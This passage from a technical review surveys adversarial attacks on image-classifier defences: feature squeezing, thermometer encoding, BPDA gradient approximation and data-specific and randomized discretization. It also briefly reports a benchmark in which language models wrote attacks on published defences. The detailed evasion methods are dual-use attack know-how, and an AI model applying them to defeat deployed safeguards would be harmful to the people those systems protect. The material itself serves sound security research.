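The reply also covers only MNIST. Xu and colleagues explain that their colour-image detectors use the non-local means squeezer, and that they had no version of it for TensorFlow, the software the attack ran on. They acknowledge the CIFAR-10 results of He and colleagues in a footnote but report no adaptive test of their own on colour images.

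The argument from a stricter threshold does not apply to colour images either. Squeezing disturbs clean photographs more than clean digits, so the newer CIFAR-10 detector has a more lenient threshold, 1.1402 compared with the 0.3076 that He and colleagues worked under. Their CIFAR-10 examples averaged 0.168, below both thresholds. However, those examples had not been tested against the third squeezer, non-local means, which might still have stopped them.

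The dispute is partly about what counts as a small change. He and colleagues measured L2 distance and judged their images by eye, and they called even the MNIST change of 4.76 very small. Xu and colleagues looked at the largest change to any pixel and saw digits that a person would question. The same MNIST images can fit both descriptions. This matters less on CIFAR-10, where the changes were far smaller.

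### Stronger attacks that ignore the detector

An attacker may not need to know about the squeezers to bypass feature squeezing. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran standard attacks at stronger settings against the newer MNIST and CIFAR-10 detectors, using Xu and colleagues' classifiers and thresholds. None of the attacks took the detection score into account.

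The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting, which is the margin by which the logit of the wrong class must exceed all the others. With a small margin, the image lies just inside the region of the wrong class, and squeezing can easily tip it back. A larger margin puts it deeper inside, so that the squeezed copy is more likely to receive the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues had used a confidence of 10. Sharma and Chen raised it step by step, for the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack and for EAD, a variant that also penalizes the sum of the absolute pixel changes and so tends to alter fewer pixels. The table gives the share of 100 random test images on which each attack caused any wrong label and escaped detection:

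| Confidence | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 24% | 32% | 46% |
| 30 | 64% | 95% | 78% | 78% |
| 40 | 87% | 97% | not reported | not reported |
| 50 | not reported | not reported | 96% | 94% |
| 70 | not reported | not reported | 100% | 100% |

The high detection rates reported in 2017 for Carlini-Wagner attacks depended on the attack's confidence setting. Targeted attacks at a confidence of 10 almost never evaded the CIFAR-10 detector, consistent with Xu and colleagues' results. Targeted attacks at a confidence of 50 evaded it more than 90% of the time.

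Attacks that ignore the detector require larger changes. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change of the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 0.274 at a confidence of 10 to 1.416 at 50. He et al. had needed a change of 0.601 against their version of the detector, although with a different classifier and without non-local means. Sharma and Chen describe the visible distortion as minimal even at high confidence.

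They also ran BIM, which they call I-FGSM, and raised its limit on pixel changes until its success rate stopped improving. On CIFAR-10, it evaded the detector on every image with a limit of 0.07, or about 18/255, when any wrong label counted as success. It needed 0.30 when the label was chosen in advance. On MNIST, it reached 100% only at 0.9, where the digits were clearly distorted. The MNIST examples from the other attacks did not answer the objection about visible changes either, since their largest pixel changes averaged at least 0.57.

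### Adaptive attacks on the colour detectors

The missing test on colour images came from Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, who needed a baseline for their own detector. They attacked all three squeezers at once, non-local means included, by adding the detection scores to the quantity that the attacker minimizes:

loss = cross-entropy(h(x′), target) + Σᵢ ‖h(x′) − h(Fᵢ(x′))‖₁

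Here h(x′) is the classifier's list of probabilities for the altered image, and F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the squeezers. The cross-entropy term falls as the classifier gives the attacker's label a higher probability, and the other terms fall as the outputs before and after squeezing get closer. Yu and colleagues used BPDA for rounding and non-local means, so the optimizer had a usable gradient for every squeezer and did not rely on chance to find a suitable image.

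They tested 1,000 images from each dataset and kept every pixel change within 0.1 during the search. With the threshold set to flag 10% of clean images, feature squeezing detected these shares of the adversarial examples:

| | Attackers unaware of the detector | Adaptive, PGD loss | Adaptive, Carlini-Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet-101) | 73.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG-19) | 89.2% | 0.8% | 2.1% |

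Feature squeezing caught fewer adversarial images than the 10% that flagging at random would have caught, because the attack had pushed their scores below those of most ordinary photographs. On a second ImageNet network, Inception-v3, feature squeezing caught 6.2% and 1.3%.

The limit of 0.1 is generous, about three times the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10, and Yu and colleagues note that it often leaves visible distortion. They give no adaptive result for feature squeezing at a smaller limit, but their tests with unaware attackers support Sharma and Chen. On ImageNet, again with 10% false alarms, feature squeezing caught 33.6% of examples made with the Carlini-Wagner loss at a limit of 0.03, and only 2.0% at 0.1.

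An attacker can also evade the detector without using gradients. In *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021) altered CIFAR-10 images with imitations of five Instagram filters, which change properties such as contrast and saturation. Using only the outputs of the classifier and the detector, an evolutionary algorithm searched for filter sequences and strengths that caused many wrong labels and few detections. After a search on 200 images, they applied the single best combination to 9,800 others. Depending on the version of the algorithm, it changed the labels of 56% to 64% of the images, and feature squeezing flagged 3.4% to 4.5% of those whose labels changed. These results are not directly comparable with those of the other attacks because this attack does not limit the size of the change, but the filtered images can still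 look like normal edited photographs.

### Secret rounding and the standard of 2026

Kaul and colleagues have revived unpredictable rounding in their detector. They multiply each pixel value by a power of ten, drop the fractional part, and move the result to a neighbouring prime number. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether it goes to the prime below or the one above. With a factor of 100, a value of 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. The detector compares an image's neighbours among the rounded images with its neighbours in the network's internal representation.

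Kaul and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knows everything except the secret bits and optimizes over guesses about them, much as the 2018 attacker targeted several cut-offs. Detection stayed at 84% to 90% on three datasets of small images. This is better than the result for random cut-offs, but the defence's designers also devised the attack. After breaking thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that each defence needs an attack tuned to it by hand.

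Kaul and colleagues tested feature squeezing itself only against attacks that were not designed to evade its detector. The detector distinguished clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images 82.7% of the time under AutoAttack, a widely used set of automated attacks on classifiers. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on another detector, sets a stricter standard, under which researchers attack each detector directly, check that the changes stay within the stated limit, and report how often the attack succeeds. The 82.7% figure applies only to attackers who don't account for feature squeezing, although the defence has been public since 2017.

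Feature squeezing still makes attacks harder, but later work has reduced even that effect. The 20 seconds per digit that Xu and colleagues measured came from a search that handled rounding by trial and error. With BPDA, Yu and colleagues ran their ImageNet attacks for only 50 steps. The attacker also has to make larger changes, which a person can sometimes notice on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the detector that He and colleagues attacked raised the average change from the equivalent of about 1/255 per value to about 3/255, which is still too little to see.

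## Thermometer encoding and gradient estimates through rounding, 2017 to 2018

Feature squeezing still gives the network one number per colour value. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaced that number with a row of binary digits so that the network could learn a separate response to each level of brightness. It reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack, compared with 50.00% for the best earlier defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 30% with a method that works on most kinds of rounding.

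### A code for each pixel

The code works like the column in a thermometer. With ten levels, digit k is 1 if the pixel is greater than k/10 and 0 otherwise. A pixel of 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6, so its code is 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues swap the ones and zeros and write 0000001111, which carries the same information.

They also tested a one-hot code, which has a single 1 at the position of the pixel's level:

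| Pixel | Rounded | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.15 | 0100000000 | 1000000000 |
| 0.66 | 0.65 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 |
| 0.92 | 0.95 | 0000000001 | 1111111110 |

Any two different one-hot codes differ in exactly two digits, so the code for 0.66 is as far from the code for 0.72 as from the code for 0.13. Thermometer codes preserve the order of the levels. The codes for 0.66 and 0.72 differ in one digit, and those for 0.66 and 0.13 differ in five.

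The argument for thermometer encoding builds on Goodfellow and colleagues' point that small changes to many pixels add up because a unit's response to each pixel is linear. Ordinary rounding turns that response into even steps but leaves its average slope unchanged. In a thermometer code, each digit has its own weight, so a pixel of 0.66 contributes the sum of the first six weights. If only the fifth weight is large, all pixels up to 0.5 contribute almost nothing and all brighter ones contribute about the same amount. The network can therefore learn a version of the 1-bit filter whose cut-off is set by training.

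On MNIST, the adversarially trained networks learned something like this, so changing a pure black or pure white pixel by up to 0.3 barely altered what reached the rest of the network. Thermometer encoding can also preserve every value in an 8-bit image if it uses 256 levels. Most experiments used 16, which added only 0.08% to the number of weights on CIFAR-10.

### The discrete attack

Buckman and colleagues could not run PGD on these networks because no useful gradient passes through the coding step. They needed a strong white-box attack for testing and adversarial training, so they designed two that work directly on the codes.

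Discrete gradient ascent considers the levels within ε of each pixel's true value, uses the gradient with respect to the code to estimate how much each would raise the loss, and switches the pixel to the level with the highest estimate. Logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA) instead keeps a score for every permitted level, converts the scores into proportions with a softmax, and feeds the network a blend of the codes in those proportions. The blend changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient steps can adjust them. At the end, each pixel takes the level with the highest score. LS-PGA was the stronger attack in every case, and Buckman and colleagues used it for all their main results.

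A workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* gives the full results. On CIFAR-10, with 16 levels and ε = 0.031, or about 8/255, they were:

| | Clean images | One-step attack | Seven-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unmodified pixels | 94.29% | 46.15% | 1.66% |
| Ordinary training, rounded pixels | 93.49% | 43.89% | 3.57% |
| Ordinary training, thermometer code | 94.22% | 48.50% | 50.50% |
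| Adversarial training, unmodified pixels | 87.67% | 59.70% | 41.78% |
| Adversarial training, rounded pixels | 85.75% | 53.53% | 42.09% |
| Adversarial training, thermometer code | 89.88% | 80.96% | 79.16% |

Buckman and colleagues compare their results with the 50.00% that Mądry and colleagues published for seven-step PGD, though their own replication of that result reached 41.78%. Plain rounding to the same 16 levels added less than two points under the seven-step attack, with or without adversarial training, so the apparent gain came almost entirely from the encoding.

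On MNIST, the one-hot code raised the best published accuracy only from 93.20% to 94.30%. The thermometer code reached 94.02%, slightly below plain rounding at 94.23%. Without adversarial training, the network's accuracy was 0% with either code.

### Why a zero gradient gives no protection

Rounding is a step function. Inside a bin, a small change to the pixel leaves the output unchanged, so the slope is zero. At a bin boundary the output jumps, and no slope exists. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a pixel is the product of two others:

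slope for the pixel = (slope of the loss at the rounded value) × (slope of the rounding)

The second factor is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero too, however sensitive the classifier is. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, and PGD never moves from its random starting point. These attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. For example, the 2-bit rule of Panda and colleagues turns values from 128 to 191 into 160 and values from 192 to 255 into 224. The slope at 190 is zero, but raising a pixel from 190 to 192 raises the value that the network receives by 64.

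He and colleagues had relied on chance to find images that survive rounding. Athalye and colleagues made the rounding part of the search.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

The forward pass computes a network's output and loss from the image, and the backward pass computes gradients from the loss back to the image. BPDA runs the real defence in the forward pass and replaces only the non-differentiable step in the backward pass.

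In the simplest case, a defence applies a function g to the image before an ordinary classifier f, and g(x) is close to x. Rounding fits this description. An attacker can then pretend on the backward pass that g is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker rounds the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and applies that gradient to the unrounded one. Researchers already knew this method as the straight-through estimator, and used a version of it to handle the sign function when training binarized networks. Athalye and colleagues applied it to attacks.

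One step on a single pixel shows the difference. Suppose the pixel is 190, the rounding is the 2-bit rule above, and the loss of a toy classifier is (z/100)², where z is the rounded value. The slope of this loss is 2z/10,000. With a step size of 2/255, the calculation is:

| | Exact gradient | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded value | 160 | 160 |
| Loss | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Slope of the loss at 160 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
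| Slope used for the rounding | 0 | 1 |
| Slope for the pixel | 0 | 0.032 |
| Pixel after the step | 190 | 192 |
| New rounded value | 160 | 224 |
| New loss | 2.56 | 5.02 |

A pixel that starts at 185 takes longer. It moves to 187, 189 and 191 while the network's input stays the same, then crosses into the next bin at 193, still within a limit of 8/255. A pixel that starts at 150 cannot leave its bin within that limit, whichever gradient is used, so BPDA can only find changes that rounding already lets through.

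The general form covers any layer of a network, including layers whose output looks nothing like their input. The attacker picks a smooth function that approximates the layer and uses its slope only on the backward pass. The slope is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to matter less over many steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both directions was much less effective against thermometer encoding, and useless against another defence they studied, because the attack then targets a smooth model that differs from the one in use.

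For a thermometer code with l levels, their stand-in for digit k is:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For a pixel of 0.66 and ten levels, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every positive value up to 1 gives the real code, 1111110000. The published formula rounds down, which would make all ten digits zero, so it must be a misprint. The first six values rise with the pixel, so the slope for the pixel is the sum of the slopes for the first six digits. This is only a rough guide, because the seventh digit flips if the pixel rises past 0.7, but the stand-in assigns that digit a slope of zero.

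### Thermometer encoding under BPDA

The rough guide was good enough. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, Athalye and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| | LS-PGA | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer code, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer code, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

At ε = 0.015, half the limit, the accuracy of the thermometer-coded network with ordinary training fell to 1%. The code alone therefore gave no measurable protection. Adversarial training on unmodified pixels, which can be attacked without BPDA, kept 47% accuracy in the paper's summary of results and 50% in its graph. Adding the thermometer code to adversarial training made the network easier to attack.

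Athalye and colleagues blame the training attack, LS-PGA, because the examples it taught the network to resist were weak. The comparison does not show how a thermometer-coded network would perform if it were trained on BPDA examples instead. Part of the gap between the attacks may also come from the number of iterations, since Buckman and colleagues ran LS-PGA for seven steps on CIFAR-10, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations in their attacks.

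An attacker can also defeat thermometer encoding without the weights or any knowledge of the defence. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, attacked the same adversarially trained thermometer network using only its logits. They added random noise of various strengths to the test images, recorded the network's logits for each noisy copy, and trained four ordinary networks, which have usable gradients, to reproduce those logits. Adversarial examples made using these substitutes fooled the original network on all 100 test images, with an average L2 change of 2.79.

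That change is larger than the 8/255 limit allows, because moving every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 produces an L2 change of only about 1.7. The 100% success rate of Hashemi and colleagues is therefore compatible with the 30% accuracy that Athalye and colleagues found.

### Five signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They list five signs that a test has run into masked gradients:

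1. One-step attacks perform better than iterative attacks. An iterative white-box attack should be strictly stronger than a single step, so a worse result suggests that its search is stuck.
2. Black-box attacks are better than white-box attacks. An attacker who has the weights can also run every attack that does without them.
3. Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success. An attacker with no limit can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to 0%.
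4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples. If 100,000 or more random points within the limit include an adversarial example where a gradient-based attack found none, the gradient was a poor guide.
5. Increasing the distortion bound does not increase success. A larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does, and more besides.

They warn that the list may not catch every case, so passing all five checks does not prove that a defence works.

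Two signs of gradient masking were visible in the thermometer results before anyone had broken the defence. With ordinary training, the thermometer-coded network was less accurate under one step of the discrete attack (48.50%) than under seven (50.50%), although more steps should make an attack stronger. With adversarial training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.16% under the white-box attack but only 67.96% on examples transferred from an adversarially trained network that used unmodified pixels. The gap was wider on SVHN, the house-number dataset, at 94.77% against 48.67%. Athalye and colleagues cite the CIFAR-10 gap as evidence of masking. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had shown the expected order, with higher accuracy under a transferred attack than under a white-box one.

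Carlini (2024) reports in *yet another broken defense* that a leading security conference accepted a defence in 2024 even though the paper's own figures showed that its evaluation was faulty. The evaluation code contained a bug, and changing one line reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, including thermometer encoding, from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The papers all claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Some contained a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. Others made random choices at test time, so a gradient computed for one draw was unreliable for the next. Two ran a long chain of computations, along which gradients can vanish or explode.

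For random defences, Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. They report these accuracies for each defence without any added adversarial training, except for the last two rows, where adversarial training is the defence:

| Defence | Method | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Codes each pixel in binary digits | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
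| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects unusual distances between an image and its neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, rounds, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Drops activations at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
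| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made for an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the datasets and limits differ. Cascade adversarial training was tested at a limit of 0.015, about half that of the other CIFAR-10 defences. But its designers had claimed only about 16% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either form of adversarial training below the claimed figure. Of the seven masking defences, they circumvented six completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

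Guo and colleagues had tested five input transformations on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, and two methods that rebuild the image from a sample of its pixels or from patches of clean photographs. The strongest kept accuracy above 60%. Bit-depth reduction served only as a baseline. Athalye and colleagues attacked bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression with the identity version of BPDA, cropping with EOT, and the two rebuilding methods with both techniques. Against the strongest transformation, they made the classifier output their chosen label for every image, using the smallest perturbation that Guo and colleagues had considered.

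They give no separate accuracy for bit-depth reduction. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues measured it later, in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020), by running BPDA on 100 ImageNet photographs that an Inception-v3 network had labelled correctly. Within 50 rounds, accuracy with bit-depth reduction fell below 5%, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time.

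### An attempt to defeat BPDA

Qiu and colleagues ran that test as a baseline for their own defence. They reasoned that the identity version of BPDA works because g(x) is close to x, so a defender should choose a transformation that changes the image a lot without changing the predicted label. They also wanted the transformation to be random and to have no usable gradient.

Their preferred design first applies a form of JPEG compression. It then divides the image into a grid and randomly stretches or squeezes each part, which shifts most pixels and drops some. This changed the images by 0.194 on average (root mean square, with pixels from 0 to 1), compared with 0.071 for bit-depth reduction. Accuracy on clean images was 95%.

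Against BPDA combined with EOT, the defence kept 58% accuracy, and the attack produced its chosen label on only 7% of the images. Qiu and colleagues then defeated their own defence with a different attack. The random distortion, unlike the compression, has a usable gradient, so they ignored the compression, ran EOT on the distortion alone, and tested each resulting image against the full defence. This attack succeeded on 40% of the images after 50 rounds and on 90% after 10,000, when accuracy had fallen to 8%.

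They considered this attack impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours. Compressing the image three times instead of once also kept the attack's success rate below 50% for the full 10,000 rounds. Athalye and colleagues, however, argue that a defence is no more robust because it takes longer to attack, and that a test should allow the attacker at least several thousand iterations.

The general form of BPDA also suggests a more direct attack that uses real gradients for the distortion and substitutes the identity only for the compression. Whatever the outcome of that attack, the approach offers little to a defender who only rounds pixels. Rounding keeps a photograph recognizable by staying close to the original values, and this closeness makes the identity a good substitute for rounding when estimating gradients.

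### Automating the attack

BPDA still requires someone to read the defence's code, find the step that blocks the gradient and choose a replacement. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could do this. It included 51 implementations of published defences and 24 more that Carlini and Kurakin had rewritten in 2020 as clear exercises for a self-study course. A model received the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, and had to write a program that produced adversarial examples. An attack counted as successful if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

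The models worked in four stages. The most successful one on the published code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these numbers of the 51 implementations:

| Stage | Completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Attack with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack with an iterative method | 11 |

When the model could run a defence but not obtain a gradient, the cause was nearly always a step with no obvious smooth replacement. In one case, it wrote a stand-in whose gradient was the sum of the input pixels, which the software accepted but which gave the attack no direction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke 18 of the 24 teaching exercises.

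These totals cover defences of every kind and don't include a separate success rate for discretization. They also date from early 2025, and language models have improved greatly since. Much of the difficulty had little to do with the defences. No model broke any of the 16 implementations written for the first version of TensorFlow, mainly because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of an attempt at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

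## Why rounding protects simple images and not colour photographs

BPDA gives an attacker a usable gradient through rounding, but the attacker still cannot change a pixel by more than the perturbation limit. Rounding therefore protects an image better when fewer of its pixels are close enough to a bin boundary for the attacker to push them across.

The 2-bit rule of Panda and colleagues has four levels and bins 64 wide. Suppose an image contains every value from 0 to 255 equally often, and an attacker adds 8 to each pixel. Only the values 56 to 63, 120 to 127 and 184 to 191 cross a boundary. These are 24 of the 256 values, and each of them jumps by 64:

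| | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels that change | 100% | 9.4% |
| Size of each change | 8 | 64 |
| Average change over all pixels | 8 | 6 |
| Root-mean-square change | 8 | 19.6 |

Rounding has concentrated the perturbation in fewer pixels without removing it. The root-mean-square change, which gives large changes more weight, has more than doubled. Coarser bins don't solve the problem, because doubling their width halves the number of pixels that cross a boundary but doubles the size of each jump. The average change falls from 8 to 6 here only because the top bin has no boundary above it.

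The average matters because a unit in the network adds up small changes to many pixels, as Goodfellow and colleagues explained. If the attacker shifts every pixel in the direction that raises a unit's weighted sum, rounding leaves about three quarters of the increase. In a CIFAR-10 image, about 288 of the 3,072 colour values would still jump to another level.

Most pixels in MNIST's handwritten digits are black or nearly white, far from the 1-bit filter's single boundary, so the assumption of evenly spread values doesn't hold for these images.

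### Choosing levels to fit the data

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Data-Specific Discretization*, tried to give photographs the same advantage by choosing the levels to suit each dataset. Their defence replaces each pixel with the nearest codeword in a codebook, a short list of permitted pixel values. In a colour image, each codeword is a combination of red, green and blue values.

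To build the codebook, their program counts how often each colour occurs in the training images. It makes the most common colour the first codeword and deletes all pixels within a distance r of it. It then repeats these steps on the remaining pixels until it has k codewords. With k = 2 and r = 0.6 on MNIST, the codewords are 0 and 1, which reproduces the 1-bit filter. Standard clustering methods such as k-means worked less well.

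The codewords in a good codebook must lie far enough apart that a small change cannot move a pixel from one to another. They must also represent the images well enough for a classifier to label the discretized images.

Chen and colleagues proved that both are possible for an idealized kind of image, in which every pixel is one of a few true colours plus a little noise. Suppose the true colours are at least 176 apart, the noise is at most 22, and each codeword is within 10 of its true colour. If an attacker changes a pixel by up to 50, the pixel is still at most 22 + 50 + 10 = 82 from its own codeword and at least 176 − 82 = 94 from every other, so it rounds to the right one. The attack therefore has no effect on the rounded image, and the network only has to handle codewords that differ slightly from the true colours.

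Real photographs lack such gaps. The 300-colour codebook for CIFAR-10 used r = 16. When codewords are that close together and the perturbation limit is 8/255, a pixel between two of them is safe only if it lies almost exactly on one.

Chen and colleagues attacked their defence with BPDA and the undefended networks with PGD. The smooth stand-in for rounding was a weighted average of the codewords, with more weight on the nearer ones. The networks in this table had been trained on unrounded images:

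| Network | Limit | Codewords | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | no rounding | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| | | 2 | 98.81% | 75.3% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | no rounding | 98.40% | 92.62% |
| | | 2 | 98.17% | 97.24% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 2/255 | no rounding | 96.2% | 3.0% |
| | | 300 | 91.3% | 7.6% |
| | | 50 | 67.7% | 12.5% |
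| | | 2 | 24.2% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | no rounding | 87.3% | 45.6% |
| | | 300 | 87.3% | 46.9% |
| | | 50 | 84.3% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 4/255 | no rounding | 96.4% | 4.9% |
| | | 300 | 94.2% | 14.1% |

The first MNIST result comes from an attack designed for the 0.3 limit, a test that was missing from the dispute over feature squeezing. The attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 75.3% when only the 1-bit filter protected it, whereas the clipped attack had fooled the full detector on only 1% of digits. The filter still helped a great deal, since the same network had zero accuracy without it.

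On CIFAR-10, the two conditions conflict. Using many codewords preserves clean accuracy but adds little protection, and reducing the number ruins clean accuracy before it adds much protection. The adversarially trained network gained 1.3 points from 300 codewords, but a difference that small means little on 1,000 test images.

Retraining on rounded images eased the conflict. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network retrained with only two colours had 68.5% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under attack. With 50 colours, the figures were 89.7% and 37.1%. The accuracies under attack are large gains over 3.0%, but they were measured at an attack limit of 2/255. Adversarial training without rounding reached 45.6% at a limit four times as large.

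The ImageNet evidence is weaker. Using 300 codewords raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 27.2% to 34.8% under an attack of size 1/255, but this attack took only one step. Chen and colleagues report no effect for that network in their summary.

### A guarantee for handwritten digits

For MNIST, Chen and colleagues could sometimes prove that no attack within the limit would work. After an attack, a pixel can only round to a codeword whose distance from the original pixel is at most

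(distance to the nearest codeword) + 2ε

The 2ε arises because the attacker can move the pixel ε away from one codeword and ε closer to another. With ε = 0.1 and the codewords 0 (black) and 1 (white), 2ε is 0.2. A pixel of 0.45 is 0.45 from black and 0.55 from white. The difference is 0.1, which is less than 0.2, so the pixel can end up as either. A pixel of 0.35 is 0.35 from black and 0.65 from white. The difference is 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so the pixel must stay black.

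If m pixels can go either way, the attacker can produce at most 2^m different rounded images. A program can run the network on all of them. If every one gets the correct label, the digit is safe from every attack within the limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Chen and colleagues gave up on a digit when the number of images exceeded a cap, which was 2³⁰, or about a billion, at ε = 0.1. For larger limits they lowered the cap to as little as 2²⁵. The results for all 10,000 test digits were:

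| ε | Proved safe | Not safe | Too many images to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At ε = 0.1, this simple method beat the best guarantee the researchers knew of, 94.18%, which came from a much more elaborate method. At ε = 0.3, it guarantees almost nothing, so the 97.24% accuracy measured against one attack at that limit is not proven to hold against others.

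### From a defence to a limitation

The paper's conclusion changed between versions. In May 2018, Chen and colleagues concluded that some preprocessing of this kind could help against white-box attacks. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, the final version of 2019, which added Vaibhav Rastogi as an author, keeps the codebooks and the certificate but concludes that rounding is "unlikely to improve robustness on any but the simplest datasets" if the underlying network is not robust.

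The new argument starts from a one-pixel image for which no choice of codewords gives both accuracy and robustness. The pixel's value lies between 0 and 1, a range made up of 100 equal stripes that alternate between two classes. If there are ten evenly spaced codewords, each covers about ten stripes, half from each class, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With 100 codewords, one per stripe, a classifier can be perfect, but a change of 0.01 moves any pixel into a stripe of the other class.

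Chen and colleagues argue that an ordinary network divides the space of photographs in a similar way, with regions of different labels packed closely together. Rounding applies the same rule to every pixel, so it cannot follow the irregular borders between these regions. If the attacker can still produce many different rounded images, the network probably mislabels at least one of them.

They measured how many such images an attacker could produce. In the median MNIST digit, only about 47 of the 784 pixels could change level, which allows 2⁴⁷ rounded images. The median CIFAR-10 image with 300 codewords allowed about 300²⁷⁶, a 684-digit number. This is equivalent to choosing among four or five codewords for a typical pixel.

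Rounding does not protect the CIFAR-10 photographs well because their colours form no clearly separated clusters. The training images contain about 4 million distinct colours. The densest region runs along the line of greys from black to white, where a single colour can have more than 1.5 million pixels within a distance of 8. The program picked its codewords along this line, so they were neither far apart nor representative of strong colours. The same argument applies to thermometer encoding.

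Chen and colleagues also adversarially retrained CIFAR-10 networks on rounded images. With 50 or 300 codewords, accuracy under attack exceeded 98% on the training images but stayed below 50% on the test images. In 2018 they suggested that the networks needed more data. In the final version, in 2019, they added that adversarial training only corrects how a network labels rounded images near the training examples, and the rounded images near a new photograph may be quite different.

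An attack can fail even when there are many possible images, because a robust network could label all of them correctly. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on nearly half its test images. But that robustness came from the training, and it was almost as high without rounding.

### Adding noise before rounding

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, made rounding random to deal with pixels near a boundary. For an ImageNet photograph, their program samples 100 pixels, adds noise to them, and picks five of the resulting colours as centres, favouring colours that differ from those already chosen. It then adds fresh noise to every pixel in the photograph and replaces each with the nearest centre. The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 32 on the scale from 0 to 255. Any existing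 classifier can label the result.

Suppose two centres on a single channel are 160 and 224, so the boundary between them is 192. Without noise, an attacker who raises a pixel from 190 to 198 always changes the result from 160 to 224. With the noise, the same change only raises the chance of getting 224 from about 48% to about 57%.

Zhang and Liang turned this into a guarantee by comparing the rounded versions of the original and attacked images. Both are random, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different their probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical. The margin is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label, minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. They proved that:

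margin after the attack ≥ margin before the attack − √(2 × KL divergence)

If the KL divergence is less than half the square of the original margin, the correct label remains the most likely. A majority vote over enough runs will then return the correct label with high probability. This holds for any classifier and any attack within the limit.

With noise alone, the KL divergence between the noisy original and the noisy perturbed image is at most Nε²/(2σ²), where N is the number of colour values and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Rounding both noisy images by the same rule cannot make them easier to tell apart, and it removes most of the difference between them at pixels close to a centre. On ImageNet, the bound with rounding was about a third of the bound for noise alone.

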